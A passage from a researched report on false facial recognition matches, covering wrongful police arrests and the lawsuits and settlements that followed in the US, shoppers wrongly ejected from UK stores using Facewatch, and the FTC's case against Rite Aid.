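Gatlin could not prove an alibi. Police first approached him eight months after the assault, and he could only say he thought he had been at home with his family. The case against him collapsed because his public defender researched face recognition and challenged the lineup. An officer mentioned during questioning under oath that he had filmed the lineup. The judge watched the video in February 2024 and ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification. They dropped the charges the next month.

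Few defendants can count on such a recording. Kimberlee Williams, Reid, Dillon, Lipps and Richardson all lived hundreds of miles from the crimes, which makes an alibi easier to prove. Someone who lives a few streets from the crime and spent the evening alone may be just as innocent but have no evidence to show a prosecutor. Such people are probably underrepresented among the known cases.

### Police seldom tell suspects about the search

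A suspect who knows about a face search can ask for the probe image and the other candidates. In *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), The Washington Post investigated how often police disclose these searches. Reporters requested records from more than 100 departments and obtained arrest reports and warrants from 30, covering more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states over four years. They then searched court files and contacted defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those who answered did not know that police had used face recognition.

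In many police reports, officers didn't mention the face recognition search and wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness. In Coral Springs, Florida, the police department attached a message to every search result asking officers not to document it. The Louisiana detective who sought Reid's arrest swore that "a credible source" had directed him to Reid. Reid learned about the software from his lawyer, days after he went to jail.

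The most detailed figures are from Miami, where police ran 2,500 face searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only 1 in 16 of the people arrested had been told about the search. This figure may overstate the secrecy, because police also used the software for other purposes, such as finding the social media accounts of suspects they already knew.

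Some departments told The Washington Post that they need not disclose a search because they never make an arrest based solely on a match. The newspaper later found that 15 departments had made arrests without independent evidence, which weakens that argument.

Prosecutors must give defendants any evidence that would help show their innocence, but courts disagree about whether this covers face searches. In the vast majority of cases in Miami, police had not told prosecutors about the search, so prosecutors could not have disclosed it. Police and prosecutors there have since promised clearer disclosure. The prosecutors would not commit to reviewing the 186 past cases, so any wrongful convictions among them may remain undiscovered.

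### How many wrongful arrests there have been

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 people whom US police had wrongfully arrested because of a false face match. By 10 June, after news of Richardson's arrest, the count was 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026).

Neither count includes Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Adding him brings the total to at least 16. The ACLU leaves out Vernau, who would be the 17th, presumably because the software matched his picture correctly.

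There may be another case in Jacksonville. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports on an innocent 38-year-old man called "Nick". Without his full name, it is hard to tell whether he is already on the list.

Wrongful arrests often become public long after they happen. The ACLU's complaint gives the dates of arrest and first public report for 12 of the cases. In half of them the gap was 11 months or more, and for Kimberlee Williams it was almost five years. Some wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026 have therefore probably not yet been reported.

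Other cases may never become public. Most police departments don't have to disclose that they use face recognition, and The Washington Post found that only seven states explicitly required them to. If prosecutors drop a case early, the accused person may never learn that software was involved, and so would have no reason to contact a journalist or the ACLU.

Plea deals can also hide false matches. Francisco Arteaga, accused of an armed robbery in New Jersey, won a ruling in 2023 that he was entitled to information about the face search that had helped to identify him. New York police, who had run the search, refused to provide the information, and prosecutors reduced the charges. By then, Arteaga had spent four years in jail awaiting trial. He told The Washington Post that he was innocent but had pleaded guilty to get home to his two children. If he did not commit the robbery, his conviction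 keeps his case off lists of wrongful arrests.

The known cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests across the country have followed face searches, or how many of the people arrested were innocent.

### The police response

Police say face recognition helps them solve crimes, and there is evidence that it does. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators combined it with phone location data and social media posts, and the inquiry led to more than 1,200 convictions, according to The Washington Post. Because of the additional evidence, those cases did not depend on a face match alone.

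Police also argue that wrongful arrests are failures of investigation. After Richardson's arrest, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office called face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and pointed out that the victim had picked him from a lineup. The trade press largely agrees that the police are at fault. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* blames bad police procedure. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, criticises officers for treating candidate matches as probable cause.

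The argument is largely right about the known cases, because ordinary checks would have prevented most of them. But the face search also supplied a suspect who looked like the culprit, which made the lineup that the sheriff's office cites in its defence less reliable.

It is also unclear who should have checked the match. In Dillon's case, Jacksonville's sheriff said he would probably throw out anyone who brought him a face match as probable cause, though his own sergeant had reported the 93% match. The Jacksonville Beach police responded that prosecutors decide whether a warrant goes forward. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs Florida's face recognition database, said results are never "matches" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to rely on one. When Dillon protested at his front door, the arresting deputy replied that it wasn't his investigation.

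## What can a wrongly arrested person win in court?

People wrongly arrested by American police can sue under Section 1983, a federal law on violations of constitutional rights by state and local officials. They can seek money and a court order changing how the police work. To win, they have to show that police had no lawful basis for the arrest when they made it, so proving innocence isn't enough. After a false face match, the officer can often point to a signed warrant and a witness who picked out the suspect.

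### What the plaintiff has to prove

A false arrest claim requires proof that the officer lacked probable cause. A malicious prosecution claim concerns the criminal case that follows. The plaintiff must show that the officer helped to bring or continue that case without probable cause, that this led to a further loss of liberty, and that the case ended in the plaintiff's favour. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2022, any ending without a conviction meets the last requirement. This matters because prosecutors often drop charges without saying that the accused is innocent.

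A warrant makes a false arrest claim much harder to win. Judge Judith Levy explained the rules when she ruled against Porcha Woodruff in *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025). If a warrant looks valid and a magistrate approved it, the officer normally has a complete defence. To overcome it, the plaintiff must prove that the officer included something false in the application or left something out, and did so deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, not just carelessly. The court then removes the false statements and adds the missing facts. If the corrected application would still establish probable cause, the claim fails.

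Officers can also claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. This means that a reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. Few courts have ruled on arrests that followed a face search, so an officer can argue that no earlier decision had established that the conduct was unlawful. Judges are immune from damages for signing warrants, and prosecutors are immune for most charging decisions. The main individual to sue is therefore often the officer who applied for the warrant, even if several other people approved the application.

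### Why Porcha Woodruff lost

In January 2023 a man told Detroit police that someone had carjacked him at gunpoint after he spent part of the day with a woman he didn't know. A woman later returned his phone to a petrol station. LaShauntia Oliver, the officer on the case, thought she matched the description the victim had given and sent pictures from the station's cameras for a face search. The woman's hat covered her forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

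The face search returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff, an analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The next day the victim picked Woodruff from a photo lineup, which used a 2015 police photograph of her rather than the one the search had found. By then police had arrested a man driving the stolen car, who said the woman in the pictures was a Facebook friend called Trinidad. This gave police a way to look for the woman that didn't depend on the face search.

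Woodruff argued that Oliver's warrant application had left out three facts:

- **The lineup photograph was eight years old.** Levy found no sign that Oliver knew this, since another detective had put the lineup together, and Woodruff had not explained why the photograph's age mattered.
- **Woodruff had a tattoo on her upper right arm.** Oliver had read this in Woodruff's criminal record and had seen no tattoo in the video. Levy accepted that leaving it out might have been negligent. But the tattoo could have been small, faded or out of view, so she did not consider the omission important enough, or find that Oliver had been reckless.
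- **Woodruff was eight months pregnant.** Oliver didn't know that when she applied for the warrant.

Woodruff also argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have revealed the pregnancy. Levy replied that a court judges a warrant by what is in the application, and that Woodruff had cited no applicable law requiring an officer who knew of no evidence of innocence to investigate further. This reasoning gives officers an incentive not to check a match, since they may have to disclose any problem they find.

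*Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), a submission from outside the case, made what may have been Woodruff's best argument. It questioned whether a face match could support probable cause. If the search had tainted the lineup by supplying a look-alike, the victim's choice of Woodruff might not have justified the arrest. Woodruff's lawyer told Judge Levy that he was not adopting the argument, so she could not rule on it. She still wrote that the ACLU's points about the technology were compelling, and called the arrest "troubling for many reasons".

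Her ruling therefore does not establish that a lineup built around a face match is good enough, and another plaintiff can still raise the question. The Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* reports that Woodruff was appealing, according to her lawyer. But appeal courts seldom consider an argument that a party chose not to make in the trial court.

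The court record also describes how hard it was to undo the arrest after police knew about the mistake. Oliver realised she had the wrong woman as soon as she saw Woodruff. A superior told her to keep the questioning short and ask about an alibi. She tried to reach the prosecutors, then told the magistrate, who replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff went home that evening on a $100,000 personal bond, which required no upfront payment, and then went to hospital with contractions.

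Police kept her phone until the next day. The day after that, Oliver applied to search her phone records, without mentioning the pregnancy or the tattoo. Oliver said she wanted to "clear her even more", but police never carried out the search. Prosecutors dropped the charges 19 days after the arrest.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a similar suit to continue. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution over the cheque fraud case that prosecutors dropped. He alleges that Kilmer relied on a face match alone, although such matches are only leads under the department's policy.

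Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech, which cites Reuters. He also found "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Meredith refused him immunity at this stage. The refusal is easier to understand if the right is described without mentioning the software, because officers have long had to be truthful in warrant applications. They don't need a precedent about AI to know that they should not hide where an identification came from.

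A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case this early generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Meredith has therefore not decided whether Kilmer had other evidence, whether he misled the magistrate on purpose or what Osorio should receive. Kilmer can raise immunity again once the facts are clearer, and officers can often appeal before trial if a judge refuses them immunity. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

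Meredith's principle is also narrower than it sounds, because Osorio claims that police had only the match. In Woodruff's case the victim also picked her from a lineup, as witnesses did in many of the other known wrongful arrests. Police could comply with the principle by showing a witness the person the software suggested and treating the witness's identification as corroboration. Whether a court would accept that depends on the question Levy left open.

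Courts have also disagreed about how truthful an application based on a face match must be. In Ohio, Cleveland police used a match to identify Qeyeon Tolbert as a murder suspect, then obtained a warrant to search an apartment linked to him. An appeals court found that this did not violate his right to a truthful application, according to *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*. Tolbert is a criminal defendant and isn't suing for damages, but much the same rule about false statements and omissions applies in both kinds of case. The litigation continued in 2026, when the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers filed a brief that cites Levy's ruling (NACDL, 2026). Woodruff's defeat may therefore still help other people, because of what the judge wrote about the technology.

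Robert Dillon's suit in Florida could test the lineup question. He alleges that police left evidence they already had out of the warrant application, whereas Woodruff mostly complained about facts Oliver didn't know or hadn't looked for. A judge would still have to decide whether, with the missing facts added, the restaurant manager's confident identification was enough for probable cause. If it was, Dillon could still lose on false arrest even after proving that police omitted the evidence.

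### When a city has to pay

Under Section 1983, a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely because it employed the officer. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978). Inadequate training can also count, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights. Unlike officers, cities cannot claim qualified immunity, so a plaintiff who can prove a harmful policy or custom has a reason to sue the city as well as the officer.

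The *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the city, two individuals, and the sheriffs of Jacksonville and Pinellas County in their official capacity, which in effect means a claim against the sheriffs' offices. Dillon is also asking for a permanent injunction, a court order that could require a change in practice. The ACLU's amended complaint no longer names the Pinellas sheriff, whose office operates the database, so the remaining defendants are those who searched for Dillon and arrested him.

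A good written policy makes a claim against a city harder to win. Florence's policy helps Osorio argue that Kilmer should have known better, but if Osorio sued the city, the city could use the same policy to argue that Kilmer had broken its rules. Osorio would then need evidence that officers routinely ignored those rules. The four Florence arrests that The Washington Post found might help prove such a custom.

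Police in Nevada arrested the plaintiff in *Killinger v. Reno* after a casino's facial recognition system mistook him for someone else. He claims that the error was standard practice. If he can prove it, an officer's defence of having followed normal procedure becomes evidence against the city.

Angela Lipps is suing Fargo and one of its detectives, and the city wants the court to dismiss her suit. The police chief has admitted errors, but that may help her more in public than in court. Errors in one investigation don't prove a city policy, and to overcome a warrant, she would have to show that the detective was more than negligent.

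### What Detroit agreed to change

Robert Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody, sued in April 2021, more than a year after his arrest. The ACLU's amended complaint named Detroit, its police chief in his official capacity and the detective, Donald Bussa. The city settled in June 2024, more than four years after the arrest, for $300,000 and new rules.

Under the settlement:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because of a match followed directly by a lineup.
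- They may not put someone in a lineup on the strength of a match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, until 2028.

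The rule on lineups is the most valuable of these, because it prevents police from using a witness to confirm a look-alike. It would have ruled out the lineup in Woodruff's case unless police first found something else connecting her to the carjacking. Detroit had therefore already agreed to stop using the procedure that led to her arrest when Levy dismissed her suit over it more than a year later. A settlement can go further than a judgment because it can include safeguards that no court has said the Constitution requires, but this one binds only Detroit.

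The audit could find people who never knew that a face search was involved, including some who pleaded guilty.

There is less evidence about what the settlement has achieved. Michigan Public (2025) carried an Associated Press report that Detroit had changed its use of the technology because of Woodruff's arrest and another case. It is encouraging that the arrests of Michael Oliver, Williams and Woodruff all happened before the settlement, but later cases may not be public yet, and police may be running fewer searches. The number of lineups that officers cancelled for lack of other evidence would be a better measure.

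Randal Reid, whom police jailed for several days over thefts in Louisiana, sued in September 2023 and settled for $200,000. Two payments, his and Williams's, are too few to show what a typical claim is worth. The amounts also don't follow from time in jail, since Williams received more than Reid for a shorter detention. Both men had unusually clear evidence of a mistake and lawyers willing to spend years on the case.

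### Access to the search and limits on arrests

Someone still facing charges needs information more urgently than compensation. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* argues that if police don't disclose the face search, the defence cannot properly challenge probable cause or the truthfulness of the officer who applied for the warrant. The file the defence receives may contain only evidence police obtained after the search, such as a car or a confession.

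In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga was entitled to the facial recognition software's error rates, the original and edited versions of the probe image, the other candidates the software returned and the analyst's qualifications. He could use the candidate list to argue that somebody else committed the robbery, and edits to the image could explain a wrong match.

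New York police still withheld the material, and Arteaga took a plea deal. Such a right works better if the court can exclude the resulting identification whenever the information is missing. Otherwise a defendant in jail must choose between waiting for the records and accepting a deal.

Washington and Alabama forbid police to use a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland adopted a similar rule in 2024, three years after the arrest of Kimberlee Williams. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) discusses state laws on probable cause and other restrictions. ID Tech reports that a committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

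The words "sole basis" leave the same gap as the Kentucky ruling. If a lineup built around the match counts as additional evidence, police can comply with the law and still repeat the mistake. A state could close that gap by copying Detroit's rule, which requires independent evidence before the lineup.

As another safeguard, Jones proposes requiring police to get a special warrant before a face recognition search. This would stop them from using the software casually and create a record that defendants could ask for. However, it might not have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests, because police went wrong in how they used the search result. They were often investigating real thefts or assaults, so they could have justified the search itself.

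The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy requires police forces to use only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and to keep records of every search in line with the rules on evidence that could help a defendant. It also requires a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups, but leaves the percentage blank for each force to fill in. The records are likely to help people like Osorio more than the accuracy requirement, since a defendant can use them to challenge a match.

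### After the charges are gone

Dropping the charges doesn't restore a home or job that the person lost after the arrest. A successful suit can compensate for such losses, but the money comes too late to pay the rent that was due while the person was in jail.

"Nick", the Florida father whose case Payne investigated, lost $45,000. A court order also separated him from his daughter, though they were later reunited. A judge ordered officials to expunge the case, or remove it from official records, but a police report covered by the order remained. Someone with such an order may reasonably assume that the accusation is gone, and learn otherwise only when an employer or another police force finds it.

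Woodruff's picture was in the lineup because Detroit police still had a mugshot from eight years earlier. A wrongful arrest usually produces a new mugshot, and police in some places run face searches on their mugshot databases. Unless someone deletes the photograph, the arrest can make an innocent person more likely to appear on a candidate list in a later search.

Defendants commonly settle while denying liability, so a payment does not necessarily come with an admission of fault. Police can also admit a mistake without owing anything. Detroit police acknowledged that Woodruff was the wrong suspect, but she still lost her suit against the officer.

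## How does a shopper wrongly flagged by facial recognition clear their name?

A shopper wrongly thrown out of a supermarket isn't told what they are accused of, as someone arrested by mistake would be, and no prosecutor or judge eventually has to end the case. In Britain, the usual way to find out why it happened is to send Facewatch a photograph and proof of identity and ask whether it has an entry for that face. If it does, the shopper has to show that the entry is false, often with footage that the shop controls. If it doesn't, shop staff probably picked the wrong person, and the shopper has to start again with the retailer.

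### How a face gets onto the watchlist

Biometric Update reports in *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* that more than 125 retailers with thousands of stores use Facewatch. An entry on Facewatch's watchlist usually starts with a shop employee. According to the company's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, the shop reports an incident with a witness statement, and Facewatch reviews every report for evidence of an offence and reasonable grounds to suspect the person. Nobody has to call the police first. Facewatch also keeps the faces its cameras detect for up to seven days, so a shop can add someone who left days earlier.

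An entry on Facewatch's watchlist normally lasts 12 months from the person's last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved a weapon, an injury or a threat of either. Facewatch removes an incident if the authorities find that there was no crime, a court acquits the person or the proceedings stop. This is little help to a shopper who was never reported to the police, because no officer or court will consider the accusation.

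Campaigners doubt that shops list only criminals. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes a 2022 legal complaint by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found that the reporting categories included "urban explorer" and "other". Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition QA briefing* (2026) cites a since-deleted Facewatch video in which a manager talked about discouraging "undesirables". Facewatch's privacy notice limits the list to people suspected of unlawful acts.

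Facewatch then shares the entry with other subscribing shops nearby. In 2022 Biometric Update reported that the sharing radius was 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in rural areas, where the largest radius would cover about 6,600 square miles. More than half of all alerts come from incidents in other stores, according to Facewatch's announcement in Asian Trader's *Facewatch to launch UK-first real-time police alert capability*.

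When a camera finds a possible match, a second algorithm checks it. Facewatch's privacy notice says in one place that a trained employee then checks every alert, but in another that an alert goes out if the similarity is at least 99% or a Facewatch analyst approves the match, so a high score could bypass the analyst. The store receives pictures of the listed person, the match percentage, the type of offence and any warning, such as a history of violence. A member of staff compares the pictures with the customer and either dismisses the alert or acts on it.

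Stores can open only the incident reports they submitted. If another shop submitted the report, the employee confronting the customer can't read it and may be unable to say what the customer is accused of.

Nobody writes to people to tell them they are on Facewatch's watchlist. The company relies on signs at shop entrances and its privacy notice to meet its duty to inform people, so most of those listed presumably find out when staff tell them to leave.

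### A false entry and a correct match

On 29 April 2025, an employee at a B&M store in Cardiff called Byron Long, 66, a thief in front of other customers and told him to leave. The employee said cameras had shown him stealing goods worth £75 on 9 April. Long had actually bought cat treats for £7, according to Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*.

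Long was lucky to hear a date and an amount, because he then knew which footage to ask for. He eventually got the footage, which showed him paying at the till in a Red Bull Formula 1 jacket. B&M apologised, confirmed that his data was no longer on the Facewatch system and offered him a £25 voucher, which he rejected as an insult. Facewatch suspended the user who had submitted the report.

*Shopper falsely accused following misuse of facial recognition technology* (Shipton, 2025) reported that by September 2025 Long had complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. In February 2026, more than nine months after the incident, the ICO was seeking information from both companies.

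The manager's check at the door could not have helped the shopper, because the match was correct. The footage from 9 April would have cleared him, and B&M could have watched it before anyone reported him.

In February 2026, staff at a Home Bargains told Ian Clayton, a retired health and safety professional from Chester, that the facial recognition system had identified him as a shoplifter and that he had to put everything down and leave. According to SmarterArticles, he rang the number on the Facewatch poster and heard a recording that told him to send an email. He had to make a subject access request, a legal demand to see the data an organisation holds about you, to find out that someone had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident.

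The alleged thefts can be minor or long past. Home Bargains accused a 64-year-old woman of stealing paracetamol worth less than £1, and she has made a legal complaint (Big Brother Watch's *My mum is "scared to go shopping alone"* (2025)). At Sports Direct, a woman was flagged for supposedly stealing a pair of shoes the year before (Big Brother Watch's *Sports Direct facial recognition error wrongly flags innocent woman as a thief* (2026)). Few people could say where they were on the day of an alleged theft, and the shop may no longer have the footage.

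### An alert about somebody else

Sainsbury's staff told Warren Rajah to leave a store, although he had never been on Facewatch's facial recognition watchlist. According to Pavlyuk's BBC report, *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*, three members of staff approached him, and one looked from her phone to his face and back before nodding to her colleagues. When he asked why he had to leave, they pointed to a poster in the window and told him to contact Facewatch.

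Facewatch was the wrong company to contact, since the shop had made the mistake. It checked the shopper's photograph and passport, told him that it "did not play any part" in what had happened, and sent him back to Sainsbury's, which offered a £75 voucher. Eastern Eye reported that staff had removed him "on Tuesday", so he seems to have had his answer within days.

Facewatch says the law requires it to check someone's identity before disclosing sensitive information. Without this check, anyone could ask whether a neighbour was a suspected thief. The company says it deletes the proof of identity once it has verified the person. Still, Rajah had to give his passport details to a company that had no record of him. Sainsbury's could probably have found the mistake without those details by comparing the alert with its own footage.

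On 6 August 2026, two managers at Sainsbury's in East Dulwich told Matt Arnold to leave because of an incident "earlier in the week", according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury's pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. He had scanned his shopping and loyalty card at a self-service checkout and was waiting for someone to approve a purchase of alcohol. Arnold recalled a member of staff saying that the AI had identified him. Head office contacted him the next day to apologise. Sainsbury's told the BBC that no store manager had wrongly approached anyone before.

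By November, staff in Bromley had mistaken Monia Indge, who has terminal cancer, for someone the system had flagged, removed her from the store and banned her from Sainsbury's nationwide (Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026)). The extra training after Rajah's case and the suspension of the cameras after Arnold's each applied to a single store, so neither would have protected a customer in Bromley.

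### A wrong match

Outsiders can seldom document a wrong match, because they would need to see both the alert and the stored picture. The BBC's *I was misidentified as shoplifter by facial recognition tech* (2024) describes the closest thing to a documented case in a British shop, that of a woman it calls Sara. Less than a minute after she walked into a Home Bargains to buy chocolate, an employee called her a thief. Staff searched her bag, led her out and told her she was banned from every store using the technology.

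Facewatch later wrote to Sara admitting an error. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition misidentifies woman as a shoplifter* (2024) adds that the company reportedly called it mistaken identity. That suggests a wrong match, but a shop could instead have attached her picture to someone else's theft. Facewatch and Home Bargains declined to comment to the BBC. The published accounts mention no payment or voucher, and it isn't clear what proof she had to supply or how long she waited for the letter.

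The BBC report also describes a police case in which the man flagged had a way to clear himself that a shopper lacks. In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, who works for a youth charity, near London Bridge after a live camera flagged him as a wanted man. They held him for 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints. He says they let him go only after he handed over a copy of his passport. The BBC understood that a family resemblance might have caused the mistake.

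Showing a passport may not clear a wrongly flagged shopper, because the shop's watchlist entry may contain only a face and an alleged theft. Facewatch stores a name only if it has one. Without a name to compare, shoppers can prove who they are but not that they aren't the person in the picture. A passport can resolve a mistaken police match if the man they are looking for has a different name.

### Whose human error?

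The companies blamed human error for what happened to Long, Rajah and Arnold. That is partly right, but the people who made the errors had different jobs, and some of them were supposed to be the safeguard.

In Long's case, Facewatch pointed out that users must confirm the accuracy of what they submit. Facewatch also promises to review every incident, but it let this false report through. Perhaps the reviewer could check only that the report was complete and plausible. If so, the review offers little protection against an employee who has misunderstood what happened at the till.

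In Arnold's case, Facewatch said it had sent a correct alert, which Sainsbury's then mishandled. Sainsbury's agreed that the technology wasn't to blame. It reassured customers that the system was 99.98% accurate and that a trained manager reviews every match, although two managers had just thrown out the wrong man. Both companies count human review as part of the system when they describe its safeguards, but not when they explain a mistake.

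It is also hard for a wrongly flagged shopper to know which company to complain to. Facewatch advertises that it takes sole legal responsibility for the data across its network, but the shop still decides whether to remove somebody. A customer who has been told to leave doesn't know whether the mistake was in the watchlist, the match or the manager's judgement, so they can't tell which company could correct it.

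In late October 2026, people who said that shops had falsely accused them gathered at the House of Commons for a meeting sponsored by Big Brother Watch. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked whether one case was due to an algorithm glitch, a shop worker's honest mistake or something else, according to Tech Times UK's *I Was Scared To Go Into a Shop* (2026). A select committee could have held an inquiry and asked Facewatch and the retailers to give evidence in public.

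TechRadar's *Shaking from head to toe*, which covers the meeting, reports that Home Bargains threw out a man who had gone in for vitamins. He was afraid to enter a shop afterwards. Budgens accused a woman of taking "loads of meat" a week earlier, though she and her husband said they had not been there for months. Staff elsewhere reportedly stopped a woman when the system had flagged people walking in behind her, which would be the same kind of mistake as in Rajah's case. People at the meeting said the signs at shop entrances gave too little information to help in a dispute.

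These are the shoppers' own accounts. The cause is unknown in most cases, and so is the total number of cases. Facewatch sends more than 50,000 alerts a month, so the publicised mistakes are a very small fraction of the total, but they involve only people who complained and found someone to listen.

### The case for the cameras

Retailers have a serious problem with violence. Sainsbury's *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026) cites an industry figure of 2,000 incidents of violence and abuse a day across British shops. It also cites a survey by Usdaw, the shop workers' union, in which 77% of workers had experienced verbal abuse and 53% had received threats. Interim results from a later Usdaw survey were slightly lower, at 71% and 48%, and 9% of workers reported being assaulted.

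Sainsbury's reports that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% in its two trial stores, and that 92% of offenders did not return. Some effect is plausible, since New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner found a similar system effective. But the British figures cover only two stores over about four months, and Sainsbury's did not compare them with results from similar stores without cameras. Some offenders would have stayed away anyway, and others may have stolen from nearby shops instead.

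In a survey of more than 2,000 people for Sainsbury's, 56% supported using facial recognition to protect staff and customers, according to The Grocer. People might answer differently if the question mentioned the risk of a false accusation.

Sainsbury's had facial recognition cameras in two stores in September 2025 and in 55 by July 2026, when it planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Grocery Gazette's *Sainsbury's ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, called the expansion "a shameful decision that treats customers like suspects" (Big Brother Watch's *Sainsbury's to expand live facial recognition use to 200 shops* (2026)). The full expansion would nearly quadruple the number of stores with cameras, and cases like Rajah's would increase in proportion if managers kept confusing customers at the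 same rate.

### Alerting the police within seconds

In June 2026 Facewatch announced that it would also alert the police, in an average of four seconds, when the most serious offenders enter a shop. Its chief executive, Nick Fisher, says that a small number of prolific offenders commit most retail crime and that more of them now threaten staff with weapons. An early warning could bring officers to the shop before anyone gets hurt. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that civil liberties groups called the plan a "dangerous escalation".

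SmarterArticles reports that Facewatch began testing a related service, Facewatch Live, on 23 October. Shops can use it to compile incident reports, witness statements and footage into case files for the police. The company declined to say which forces, or how many, were accepting the files.

In four seconds, a second algorithm can check a match and an analyst can perhaps glance at two photographs, but a manager can't find the customer and compare their face with the alert. Police could therefore be on their way before the review that Sainsbury's promises has taken place. If the entry itself is false, the match will look correct to everyone who checks it, and officers may arrive expecting someone dangerous. A customer in Long's position would then have to explain to the police, rather than a shop assistant, that he had paid.

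## What have regulators required of shops that use facial recognition?

Regulators can see records that a wrongly accused shopper can't, and some can order a company to change how it uses its cameras or to switch them off. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone furthest. In its case against Rite Aid, it required the pharmacy chain to tell people when it put them on a watchlist and to answer their complaints in writing. But Rite Aid closed before these requirements could help many people, and they may not have helped anyone.

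### The case against Rite Aid

Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", according to the FTC's (2023) complaint in federal court. The company put at least tens of thousands of people on the watchlist and generally kept their pictures indefinitely.

Many of those pictures were poor. Rite Aid's rules called for even lighting, a neutral expression and a face turned towards the camera, but staff regularly added pictures that were blurred, dark or partly hidden by a hat. An employee told the supplier that most images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night. One picture, which carried an instruction to contact the police, set off dozens of false alerts on the day staff uploaded it.

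Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded thousands of false matches. The real number was probably higher, because they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. The FTC looked for further errors by checking where the alerts came from. More than 5,000 came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had listed the person. Some of those may have been correct, since the person could have travelled. But in over 2,000 cases, the system had recently reported the same person so far away that both alerts were unlikely to be right.

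In May 2020, Rite Aid staff in the Bronx uploaded a picture that by July had produced over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the chain's total for that period. More than 99% of these alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the alerts and marked every one of those a "Bad Match", yet Rite Aid kept using the picture.

Rite Aid had little idea how accurate the system was. It did not ask either of its two suppliers for test results, and the first supplier's contract disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. Rite Aid ran a pilot without measuring the rate of false alerts. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the system then listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

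That left store employees to catch the mistakes. They were supposed to get one or two hours of training, which didn't cover how to compare faces. The alerts generally didn't show the match score. Before asking someone to leave, employees were meant to call out the name on the watchlist entry. By July 2020 most entries had no name, and employees recorded thousands of cases of asking someone to leave because of a nameless entry.

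In one case the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police and asked her to leave before realising the mistake. Employees also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Some customers had to leave without buying medicines they needed.

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Customers in those areas were therefore more likely to have their faces scanned. The FTC also said that the system was more likely to produce false positives in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Its evidence for this is indirect, because Rite Aid had never checked whether its error rate differed by race. Alerts in those areas were significantly more likely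 to have low match scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong.

Rite Aid settled before a trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023) reports that the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. Still, many of the most damaging figures came from Rite Aid's own system alerts and employee notes.

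### How the system came to light

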